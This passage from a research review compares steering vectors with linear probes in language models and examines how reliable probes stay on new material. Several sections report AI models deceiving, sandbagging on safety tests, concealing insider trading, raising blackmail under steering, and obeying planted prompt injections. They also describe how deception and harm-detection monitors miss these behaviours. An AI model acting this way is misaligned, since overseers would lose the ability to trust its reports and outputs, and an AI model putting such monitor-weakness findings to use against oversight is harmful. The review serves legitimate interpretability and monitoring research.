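The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For truthfulness, the probes read true and false answers to the questions in TruthfulQA. Steering succeeded if it made the true answer more probable relative to the most probable false one. For sentiment, the probes read restaurant and shop reviews. The steering score was the change in the odds of positive words over negative ones after "Overall, the experience was".

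Sadeghi and Becker tried 13 values of $\lambda$ and the mean difference itself. They expressed $\lambda$ as a multiple of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per entry. The last two columns of the table show how strongly the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ steered, as a percentage of the mean difference's effect. The probe and the steering used somewhat different texts in the main test and the same kind of text in the matched test.

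| Concept | Model | Best $\lambda/\tau$ for reading | Best $\lambda/\tau$ for steering | Effect at $\tau$, main test (%) | Effect at $\tau$, matched test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 1–3 | 316 | 21 | 29 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 1 | 100–316 | 25 | 19 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.3–1 | 32 | 64 | 130 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 3 | 32 | 76 | 22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 3 | 32 | 79 | 34 |
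| Sentiment | Gemma | 1 | 10–32 | 100 | 54 |

In every row, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for reading was. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean differences had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.89. Gemma's mean difference for truthfulness still steered the model, even though its AUROC of 0.60 was not much better than guessing.

The geometry explains much of this. At $\lambda = \tau$, the directions had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference. The limit on side effects allowed pushes along them only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard as along the mean difference, which was too little to make up for their poor alignment with it.

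Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best directions for steering were closer to the mean difference than the best directions for reading. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference didn't steer the model in the intended direction. In 55 combinations, the best ranges for reading and steering didn't overlap.

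The exact location of the best steering direction was much less stable. In the main test for sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference. With matched texts, this gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell to 31% in Qwen. For truthfulness, no intermediate direction clearly beat the mean difference in the main test, but some did at other layers, or when the researchers rotated the activation towards the direction instead of adding the direction to it. The best value of $\lambda$ in one setting therefore poorly predicts the best value in another. The scores measure changes in probability, so a higher score doesn't guarantee a different reply.

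### Moving a direction to another model

Reading and steering directions also need different treatment when researchers move them from one model to another. Suppose model B's activations are the same as model A's, except that the first entry is ten times as large. Steering A by $(1,1)$ then corresponds to steering B by $(10,1)$. But a probe of $(0.25,1)$ in A has to become $(0.025,1)$ in B to give the same readings. For example, the activation $(3,1)$ in A and its counterpart $(30,1)$ in B both give a reading of 1.75.

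The rules for reading and changing a concept differ because a probe scores activations, whereas steering changes them. For this reason, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call the usual practice of adding a probe vector to an activation a "type mismatch".

For two real models, researchers can run the same neutral sentences through both and fit a matrix $M_{A\to B}$ that predicts B's activations from A's, and another, $M_{B\to A}$, for the reverse. A push $v$ and a probe $w$ then become

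$$v_B = M_{A\to B}\, v_A , \qquad w_B = M_{B\to A}^\top\, w_A .$$

*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) had already used learned maps to move probes and steering vectors between models, but it tested the probes on different pairs of models from the steering vectors. Sadeghi and Becker moved both between the same three models, which gave six ordered pairs for each concept. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. If that probe had an AUROC of 0.96, keeping 85% would mean an AUROC of about 0.89. The transferred mean-difference steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect. In 11 of the 12 comparisons, the steering vector kept a smaller share than the probe.

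When the researchers moved probes into Gemma with the rule for pushes, which is the wrong rule for probes, the probes kept at most 17% of their above-chance performance.

The finding that probes transfer better than steering is tentative. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so it understates losses near the top of the scale. On a measure without this ceiling, the probes kept 65% to 79% of their performance and were ahead of steering in nine of the 12 comparisons. However, under criteria the researchers had set in advance, nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive. The maps also fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than neutral text, which may explain some of the lost steering effect.

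### Steering towards "I don't know"

Sadeghi and Becker also tried steering the same models to admit ignorance. They asked 4,000 factual questions, such as who directed a film, and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. Each model gave one standard answer and five randomly sampled ones. A wrong standard answer counted as an *uncertain error* if none of the six answers was correct and at most two samples repeated the error, and as a *confident error* if at least four samples repeated it.

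The steering vector was the mean activation on questions with no correct answer among the six, minus the mean activation on questions with at least one. The table shows how many percentage points it added to the share of "I don't know" answers.

| Original answer | Push | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain error | Mean difference | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Uncertain error | Random, same side effect | 7 | 9 | 1 |
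| Confident error | Mean difference | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Correct | Mean difference | 7 | 3 | 1 |

Steering therefore did little about the errors that a model repeats consistently, which users would find hardest to spot. It also rarely replaced a wrong answer with a correct one. The difference between reading and steering directions was smaller here than for truthfulness. In Llama, the best probe's direction raised abstention on uncertain errors by 32 points, compared with 44 for the mean difference. In the other two models, the two directions were about equally effective.

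One can also use the probe to decide when to steer and the mean difference to steer. In Qwen, steering only the questions that the probe flagged kept 84% of the gain on uncertain errors and reduced the loss of correct answers from 3 points to 0.8. This met the researchers' target of keeping at least 80% of the gain with at most half the loss. Llama and Gemma missed the target. A simpler flag, based on how widely the model spread its probabilities for the first word of its answer, met the target in Llama but not in Qwen or Gemma, so the probe had no clear advantage for deciding when to steer.

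### Detecting an invented country and naming its capital

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, compared two behaviours of Gemma 2 2B. The first was that, when asked for JSON data, the model always put it inside a "fence" of three backticks, which marks a block of code. They took the vector that the model's output layer uses to score an opening brace and subtracted the vector for the fence. The resulting direction distinguished fenced answers from unfenced ones. Adding it in the last six layers removed the fence from every answer, which none of 100 random directions did.

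This is a favourable case because the direction's reading is close to the difference between the model's scores for the two tokens. It would be surprising if steering along a direction so close to the output did not change the model's choice.

The second behaviour was making up answers about things that don't exist. Galeone and colleagues asked 50 questions about invented things, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 similar questions about real things. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.000, but the model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. The mean difference between the groups also separated them perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse *less* often.

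This result seems to conflict with Sadeghi and Becker's because the two mean differences came from different contrasts. Galeone and colleagues compared invented things with real ones, and that difference need not produce a refusal. In the abstention experiment, the models had already declined to answer most of the questions in the "unknown" group, so the mean difference mainly separated questions the models would decline from questions they would answer correctly. A mean difference is a good candidate for steering when the two groups differ in the behaviour one wants to change.

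Another detection direction did have some effect. Galeone and colleagues built it by taking the output vectors for words that typically begin cautious answers, such as "Unfortunately", and subtracting those for words that typically begin confident answers, such as "The". Adding this direction reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40% without causing any refusals of real questions. It was about 83 degrees from a refusal direction built in the same way from words such as "cannot".

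Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between the detection and control directions doesn't reliably predict whether a probe's direction will steer a model. When they built the two directions independently, they were nearly perpendicular for the JSON format as well, although that behaviour was easy to control. Across four models, the angle between the detection and refusal directions was always 78 to 83 degrees, yet Gemma 2 2B usually made up an answer and Llama 3.2 1B always refused. A better sign was whether the direction that controlled a behaviour could also detect it. The format direction did so almost perfectly, while the refusal direction detected invented things with an AUROC of only about 0.7. However, researchers can make this check only after they have found a direction that steers.

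Galeone and colleagues also rotated the detection direction 15 degrees towards refusal. On harder questions about invented things, the rotated direction raised refusals from 40% to 73% when the names were obviously fake and from 13% to 60% when they were plausible, with one mistaken refusal among 55 questions about real things. They didn't test the unrotated direction on these questions. In a trial with 20 other questions, the unrotated direction did almost as well as the rotated one (85% against 90%), so the rotation may have contributed little.

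The models had only about 1 to 9 billion parameters, and most tests used 20 to 55 questions per condition. The largest model, Gemma 2 9B, had a similar angle between the directions but resisted the same intervention. Much larger commercial chatbots may not behave like these small models.

### Steering without a readable answer

The opposite mismatch also occurs. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied *function vectors*, also called task vectors, which make a model perform a task such as naming a country's capital. Each vector is the mean difference between activations on prompts with worked examples of the task and on prompts without them.

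Nadaf tested whether the answer was readable inside the model by applying the model's own output layer to activations from earlier layers, a technique known as the *logit lens*. It shows which words the model would rank highest if its computation stopped at that layer. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked, but the lens almost never placed the right answer among its top ten words at any layer. With country capitals in Llama-3.1-8B, adding the steering vector at layer 4 produced 88% correct answers, while the lens found the answer in at most 5.6% of cases. Only three combinations showed the reverse, a readable answer without successful steering.

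The logit lens is much more limited than a trained probe. Small neural networks that Nadaf trained to find the answers succeeded in five of the ten combinations. The lens also tests for the answer, such as "Paris", while the vector probably represents the instruction to name a capital, as Nadaf concludes. A probe trained to recognise the *task* might have worked. The experiment therefore shows that steering can succeed even when the answer isn't readable in the model's own vocabulary, but it doesn't show that a linear probe would have failed. Gemma's mean difference for truthfulness is more direct evidence that a vector can steer well and be a poor probe.

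### A gauge and a control under one label

A dashboard might show a gauge labelled "truthfulness" with a slider beneath it. If both use the same probe direction, the slider will always move the gauge, and no other direction would raise the reading as much for a push of the same length. In the birth-year experiment, a gauge based on the unregularised probe would have shown the other person's birth year after the intervention, even though the model's prediction barely changed. A designer therefore has to judge the slider by what the model writes rather than by the gauge.

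Choosing the directions for reading and changing a concept separately is safer, as TalkTuner does with its reading and control probes. The two directions may even belong at different layers. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports that, in multimodal models, steering generally worked best before the layer where probes were most accurate.

Using separate directions for reading and steering doesn't guarantee that the gauge and the slider refer to the same thing. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that a model's activations distinguished giving in to a user from agreeing because the user was right, but a simple steering vector could not change one without affecting the other. A "sycophancy" gauge could therefore measure only giving in, while a slider with the same label also made the model less willing to agree with correct statements.

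Giving up a little detection accuracy may make a probe's direction better for steering. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied 50 concepts in four models and found that the output was sensitive to only a small set of directions, equivalent to about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. When they restricted probes to such directions, median steering performance improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and detection accuracy fell by only 3%. But the sensitive directions changed with the context, and in some contexts, pushing along a concept's direction made the model less likely to express the concept.

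## How predictable are the effects of steering?

A steering vector that works on average can still fail to do what a user expects. Someone who turns up a chatbot's "formality" slider expects its replies to become more formal in every conversation, without changing in other ways. They also expect moving the slider further to have a bigger effect, and the slider to keep working when they move a second one.

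### Steering compared with asking

A user can also get formal replies by asking for them, so prompting is the obvious comparison for steering. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with steering on 500 concepts in two small chat models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with steering tested at two layers of each. The concepts came from a public list of features found by *sparse autoencoders*, networks that learn to break activations into thousands of features without labelled examples. The training set for each concept had 72 answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote to include the concept and 72 ordinary answers from the Gemma model.

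To test steering, the researchers gave the model ten everyday instructions per concept. Another language model rated each reply 0, 1 or 2 for how well it expressed the concept ($C$), how relevant it was to the instruction ($I$) and how fluent it was ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F} ,$$

or 0 if any of the ratings is 0. If the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge, a fluent and relevant reply that only hints at the bridge scores $3/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5$. A perfect reply that never mentions it scores 0, and so does one that talks about the bridge and ignores the question. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best one using half of the instructions, and reported the score on the other half.

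| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering, Gemma-2-2B | Steering, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | – | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA (small trained additions to the weights) | – | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (one vector trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
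| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Vector trained only to steer | 0.912 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Word counter | 0.914 | – | – |

Prompting was the best way to steer overall, although LoReFT matched it on the smaller model. The mean difference was among the best methods for detecting concepts, but it scored only 0.24 out of 2 for steering. Its success at detection is also less impressive because counting words worked almost as well. The linear probe detected concepts just as well as the mean difference but steered less than half as well, which fits the earlier evidence that probes can be good at detecting a concept but weak at steering.

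Later methods have done better on this benchmark. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) nearly tripled the scores of sparse autoencoders by choosing features for their effect on the output, but they still scored at most about half as high as prompting. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) introduced trained vectors whose strength varies from token to token. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that A-PSR, the version that acts on every layer, beats prompting on AxBench's overall score.

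### Inputs on which steering fails

The average effect of steering hides the inputs on which it does nothing, or the opposite of what was intended. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan and colleagues found that reliability depends heavily on the behaviour being steered, and that steering hardly changes some behaviours.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause in the activations from which researchers build the vectors. The study covers Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each training pair gives a difference $\delta_i$ between an activation with the behaviour and one without it, and the steering vector $v$ is the average of these differences. Their agreement with the vector is

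$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(\delta_i, v) .$$

If two pairs give the differences $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$, the vector is $(2,0)$ and the agreement is 0.89, so the vector suits both inputs fairly well. If they give $(3,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, the vector is $(1,0)$ and the agreement is 0. Adding this vector moves the first input in the intended direction and the second in the wrong direction.

Steering was more reliable for behaviours with higher agreement, and for those whose positive and negative examples were well separated along the vector. Braun then built vectors from seven styles of prompt. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well, and a behaviour that was hard to steer with one style tended to be hard with the others. So the difficulty seems to come mostly from how the model represents the behaviour, which a single direction may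 approximate badly.

These are tendencies across many behaviours, and they may not hold in a particular case. For example, Gemma's mean difference for truthfulness separated the examples poorly but still steered the model.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes a check to run before steering. It uses the logit lens to measure how often the right answer already ranks first at an earlier layer. Billa tested the check on 24 groups of prompts, each with two possible answers. In five models, groups with higher lens accuracy tended to be easier to steer (rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91). In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the lens was right up to 70% of the time about continents, and steering raised the probability of the target continent by 77 percentage points. For questions about odd and even numbers, the lens was right less than 5% of the time, and steering typically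 added less than one point.

The check can also help choose a layer. For five kinds of factual prompt in Gemma-2-2B, the lens found no right answers in the first 16 layers, and steering at the middle layer had little or no effect. But every answer in these tests was a single token, so they are weak evidence about a trait such as formality. The correlation was only 0.18 when Billa compared the five kinds of prompt, which differ from each other much more than the 24 matched groups do. The lens also missed some of Nadaf's successful function vectors, probably because those made the model perform a task, whereas Billa's vectors pushed it towards one answer.

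Another reason for failures is that some inputs need a harder push than others. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, keep the direction $d$ fixed but calculate the strength from the activation itself:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + (c \cdot h + b)\, d .$$

Training sets the vector $c$ and the number $b$. With $d = (1,0)$, $c = (0, 0.5)$ and $b = 0$, the activation $(3,4)$ gets a push of strength 2 and becomes $(5,4)$, while $(3,0)$ doesn't change.

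Hsu and colleagues trained $c$ and $b$ on ten example replies for each of 11 tasks. Average success rose from 65% with a fixed strength to 87% with their method in Qwen2.5-7B, and from 74% to 84% in Llama-3.1-8B. Averaged over four models, the method made almost no difference to success on positive sentiment (86% and 88%), but raised it from 42% to 76% on step-by-step mathematics. A fixed strength may therefore be enough for controlling tone but not for more complicated tasks.

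The direction mattered less than one might expect. In Qwen2.5-7B, a random direction with a trained strength succeeded 72% of the time, more than the concept's own direction with a fixed strength. In Llama-3.1-8B it did worse, at 63%. The method trains one number for every entry of the activation at every layer, plus $b$, for a total of 131,104 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B. That is closer to training a small part of the model than to adjusting a single number, so good results with this method are weak evidence about what the direction represents.

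In a widely shared demonstration, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made a small Qwen model better at mathematics by editing its weights, without any training. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the edit works by the same mechanism. It amounts to a push along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the activation.

### Effects on other behaviour

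In *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (2024), Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues warned that steering often makes models much worse at other things, and that many studies don't measure this or underestimate it. Yang and colleagues have since measured these declines for 23 methods, including prompting and further training, using AxBench's concepts and the same two Gemma models. Besides fluency and relevance, they tested language understanding, knowledge, mathematics, refusal of harmful requests, social bias and truthfulness, and averaged the declines on eleven measures into one score.

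Side effects generally grew with the strength of steering. Any method of altering activations that expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting also did more damage. On the larger model, A-PSR raised the concept rating by 1.30 points out of 2, with an average decline of 0.12 after adjusting for each measure's range. The comparison weights all eleven measures equally, and some methods beat prompting on individual measures, so a designer who cares mainly about mathematics might rank the methods differently.

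Weak steering sometimes improved the model's scores on unrelated tests. Steering in the opposite direction removed these gains or turned them into losses, which suggests that the steered concepts overlap with the skills those tests measure. Steering too weak to damage the text can therefore still have side effects.

Side effects can also be larger when users write in another language. On the smaller model, steering with the mean difference raised the concept rating by 0.31 points whether the instructions were in English or in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. But in those four languages, relevance fell by 0.61 points, compared with 0.27 in English, and fluency fell by 0.58, compared with 0.26. With prompting, relevance fell by 0.20, compared with 0.11 in English, and fluency barely changed. A slider tested only in English might seem to work in Korean while making the replies much worse.

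A study can miss side effects if its tests are too general. When Hsu and colleagues steered models towards one task and tested them on all 11 tasks, general instruction-following hardly suffered, but performance on some narrower tasks got considerably worse.

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, show how a side effect of steering can be mistaken for success. They asked Llama-3.2-1B whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The model always answered "entailment", even when the first statement was "Alice is married to Bob" and the second was "Alice is married to Alice". They built a steering vector from the mean difference between the cases the model got right and those it got wrong, and added it at layer 13 of 16. Accuracy on the questions whose answer was "contradiction" rose from 0% to 100%.

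They then tested the same vector on questions that the model already answered correctly 99.6% of the time. Accuracy fell to 40.4%, because the model wrongly answered "contradiction" to 298 of 500 questions. Adding the vector only at the answer token had the full effect, while adding it only as the model wrote out its reasoning had none. On three other reasoning tests, simply raising the score of the word "contradiction" gave the same accuracy as adding the vector. The vector had therefore changed the model's answer and not its logic. The vector's training examples made this likely, since every success had one label and every failure had the other.

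The damage may not occur at every strength. Yuan and Vlachos report 100% accuracy on the full set of questions at strengths from 0.25 to 1, and a collapse at 1.5, the strength they used. This seems to conflict with their statement that no strength repaired the failing questions without harming the rest. Their test is still a good one for any slider, because it checks the cases that need no change.

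A slider may also change what a model says about itself without changing what it does. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026, *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*) steered four models on questionnaires about risk and on tasks that involved taking risks. They compared nine ways of building vectors and found that the directions that changed the answers were largely separate from those that changed the behaviour. A designer who tested a "caution" slider only by asking the chatbot how cautious it is could therefore release one that doesn't change the chatbot's decisions.

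### Changing the strength

In AxBench, stronger steering made replies steadily less relevant with every method. At the later layers, it generally made replies express the target concept more, but at the earlier layers, the concept's rating rose and then fell as steering got stronger. Similarly, in the experiments on Claude, adding a little anger increased blackmail, but adding a lot reduced it.

In a more extreme example, Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector $v$ that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Adding $\alpha_1 v$ produces only the first task, $\alpha_2 v$ only the second, and so on. One of the tasks is to write with negative sentiment. Hewitt trained the vector by gradient descent to make the desired replies more probable, with a penalty for departing too far from the model's normal predictions.

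This is possible because neurons respond non-linearly. Suppose the strength is $s$, and three neurons output $\max(0, s-1)$, $\max(0, s-2)$ and $\max(0, s-3)$. A later layer can combine them into

$$\max(0, s-1) - 2\max(0, s-2) + \max(0, s-3) .$$

The result is 0 for strengths up to 1, rises to 1 at a strength of 2, and is 0 again from 3 upwards. Other neurons can respond in the same way to strengths around 5 or 8. Someone who tested only strengths of 0 and 2 would see a clean effect and have no reason to expect a different one at 5.

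### Adding two vectors

Users of a dashboard will want to adjust more than one trait at a time. Zeng and colleagues had already found that some pairs of traits weaken each other when researchers add both vectors. In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer well towards their own task, but whose sum $v_1 + v_2$ steers towards an unrelated third task.

This can happen with just three neurons. Suppose they compute $\max(0, a-b)$, $\max(0, b-a)$ and $\max(0, a+b-1)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of the two vectors. At strength 1, the first vector alone activates only the first neuron, the second vector alone activates only the second, and both together activate only the third.

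A designer can't rule this out by testing each slider separately, and testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten sliders with five positions each have 9,765,625 combinations.

Hewitt presents the two experiments as counterexamples to two principles that Chris Olah of Anthropic set out in 2024. The first, "composition as addition", is that a model represents two features together by the sum of their vectors. The second, "intensity as scaling", is that a model represents a stronger feature by a longer vector in the same direction.

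### Are trained vectors a fair test?

These vectors may not reflect how models normally represent concepts. Gradient descent can set thousands of numbers to whatever values produce the chosen result, so the vectors may put the model into states that no ordinary text would. If so, Hewitt's experiments show what later layers can do with a direction, but not that the model's own concepts work this way.

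Hewitt anticipates the objection and sees no reason to call a mean difference more natural than a trained vector. The average of many activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is also an odd object, and trained vectors steer better while preserving the quality of the text. Hewitt accepts that there may be a precise definition of "natural" that excludes these counterexamples, but argues that anyone who thinks the distinction matters should provide one and show that it does.

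The evidence that trained vectors steer better is mixed. A vector trained only to steer had the lowest score in AxBench. In Yang and colleagues' tests on the smaller Gemma model, the same kind of vector raised the concept rating by 0.71 points, compared with 0.31 for the mean difference. But it also reduced relevance twice as much. Even if trained vectors do steer better, they aren't necessarily a better guide to what the model represents.

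Hewitt's claim that mean differences have no special status is better supported. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that steering vectors work almost as well after a perpendicular component is added. If later layers ignore some direction $u$, adding $u$ to a steering vector $v$ doesn't change its effect, so we can't use the output to determine whether $v$ or $v + u$ is "the" vector for the concept. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, broke down steering vectors for 950 concepts into sparse autoencoder features. The feature for the right concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. Poor labels may explain part of this result, since Wu and colleagues warn that automatic feature labels often miss abstract concepts.

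Whoever is right about naturalness, a designer can't be sure how a vector trained for its effect on the output will behave at strengths or in combinations outside its training. Hewitt's experiments don't show that a mean-difference vector would switch from one task to another, but designers still need to test its effects at different strengths.

### All concepts or only some

Hewitt's experiments refute only a strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. Hewitt cites Smith's 2024 distinction between the strong claim that *all* of a model's features are linear and the weak claim that *some* are. A single direction with strange effects disproves the strong claim if we accept it as a feature, but it doesn't disprove the weak claim, which is the one a dashboard relies on.

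Some concepts have an obvious shape other than a line. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week as a ring. Suppose the days lie evenly around a circle, with day $k$ at

$$\big(\cos(2\pi k/7),\ \sin(2\pi k/7)\big) ,$$

counting from Monday as 0. A linear probe can still read the day. The dot product with Monday's direction is 1 for Monday and at most 0.62 for any other day. This is why Hewitt regards such rings as a mild exception.

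Steering around the ring is harder. The vector that turns Monday into Tuesday is about $(-0.38, 0.78)$. Thursday lies at $(-0.90, 0.43)$, and adding the same vector gives $(-1.28, 1.22)$, which is outside the circle and still closer in angle to Thursday than to any other day. So no single vector moves every day forward by one, and a slider for the day would have to rotate the activation. Age and education have a natural order and two ends, so a line is more plausible for them, but that still needs to be tested. Csordás and colleagues found stranger shapes in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, where positions form nested layers like an onion.

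Hewitt advises treating linearity as an interesting approximation that sometimes holds, and judging each intervention by careful evaluation. Hewitt acknowledges that additive steering and linear probes often work, but this does not show that the next steering intervention will work.

### What a designer can promise

A designer can promise what a slider does only for the concepts, range of strengths and model they have tested. Results often don't carry over from one model to another. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tried three steering methods, two of them based on task or function vectors, on up to 36 models and found that their effectiveness varied widely. When a company replaces the model behind its chatbot, it has to test the sliders again.

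A useful promise would also include a failure rate. For example, a designer might report that a formality slider made replies more formal in 90 of 100 English test conversations, had no effect in 8 and made them less formal in 2. The designer might also report the strength up to which replies stayed equally relevant, and the slider should stop there. If the designer tested sliders only one at a time, the interface should allow only one to be active at a time or warn users that combinations are untested.

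If users want only control, the designer may do better to have the slider add an instruction to the prompt, since prompting matched or beat most kinds of steering in these comparisons. But users can vary the strength of steering continuously, and steering can also be used to test whether the quantity on a gauge affects the reply.

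## Do probe readings stay accurate on new material?

A probe that scores well on held-out examples can fail badly in use, because held-out examples usually come from the same source as the training examples. Real conversations may be longer or cover other subjects. The training examples may be synthetic, or may show a model acting out a behaviour because a researcher told it to. The developer may also update the model after the probe is finished.

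A probe can become inaccurate just because new prompts are longer than the ones it was trained on. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged its readings over all tokens missed 14% of these requests in new short prompts. It missed 99% when the request was placed among the code of several software projects, in prompts of up to about a million tokens.

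A probe that averages its readings over every token can miss a short request in a long prompt. Suppose each token of a 50-token request has a reading of 10, every other token has a reading of −1, and the threshold is 0. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 4.5 and the probe flags it. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the average falls to about −0.99 and the probe doesn't flag it.

Using a probe's highest readings instead of the average finds a harmful request in a long prompt, but long prompts often contain a harmless token with a high reading. One probe of this kind caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues chose a design that averages readings over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts. It also contains a small neural network, so it is not a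 linear probe.

### Deception on instruction

To get examples of a model lying, researchers usually have to ask it to lie. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on paired prompts like those in Zou and colleagues' honesty experiments, and tested it on more elaborate deceptions. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, explain that the probe learns to tell whether the model was instructed to be honest or deceptive. The training data omits the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe cannot rely on whether the statement turns out to be true.

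Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe had AUROCs above 0.96 on tests that included concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety tests (*sandbagging*). But with a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary replies, it missed 4% of the deceptive replies in one dataset (Shire and Kim, 2026, *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*).

Natarajan and colleagues tried the same method on another model, Gemma 2 9B, with ten sets of deceptive and honest replies. The average AUROC was only 0.689. It was 0.984 for a game in which the model has to be convincing, 0.518 for sandbagging, and 0.374 for a test that pressures the model to contradict facts it knows. A score below 0.5 means that honest replies usually had higher readings than deceptive ones.

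Separate probes trained on each of the ten datasets had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of them. So the activations contained something that separated the two kinds of reply, but the original probe had learned the wrong direction for finding it. This doesn't prove that a single direction for deception exists, since a probe trained on one dataset can also exploit that dataset's quirks.

The wording of the instruction affected probe performance most. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of token. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation, and the facts for 2.5%. The researchers then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing and concealment. The average AUROC rose to 0.797 when they used the best instruction for each dataset, but they chose it after seeing the results. The single best probe, chosen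 on separate examples, reached 0.721.

Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the general probe responds when the model departs from what its role calls for, even if the departure is honest. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and a customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before two crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe wrongly flagged the answer as deceptive. It also flagged ordinary fiction.

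Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found a similar gap in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on three other tasks. Its AUROC was 0.87 when the model had to confirm or deny insider trading, 0.71 when it wrote a report about its trades, and 0.61 for sandbagging. Probes trained on the new tasks scored 0.87 to 0.95.

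They then split the activations into 100 principal components and had a language model describe what each one seemed to represent. Keeping only the 19 components whose descriptions sounded general raised the score on the trading report from 0.71 to 0.88, without using any examples from that task. For sandbagging, it raised the score only to 0.66. The components with the most influence on the original probe tended to reflect surface features of the role-play examples.

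Testing a probe on a new topic is a weaker test of whether it stays accurate on new material if the format stays the same. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about history had a perfect AUROC on lies about geography and science. But each subject had only 12 facts, and the lies shared a template, which the probe may have learned to recognise.

### Rare behaviour and false alarms

Even a probe that stays accurate can produce mostly false alarms when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 contains deception, and a probe catches 95% of those cases and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among 100,000 conversations, it flags 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only 95 of its 1,094 alerts, about 9%, are correct. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of deceptive conversations, $t$ the share of them that the probe catches and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

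$$\Pr(\text{deceptive} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f} .$$

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the alerts to be correct. AUROC is a poor guide to performance at such a strict threshold. Suppose 8% of harmless examples have higher readings than every harmful example, and the other 92% have lower readings than every harmful example. The AUROC is then 0.92, but a threshold that flags 5% of harmless examples catches no harmful ones.

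Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, used a probe to predict whether an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, would obey a malicious instruction planted in the data it had just read. The probe's AUROC was 0.922, but with a threshold meant to allow false alarms in 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once in ten attempts. Two thresholds that Gao had set for a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on new cases.

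Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If each check has a false-alarm rate $p$ and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ checks is

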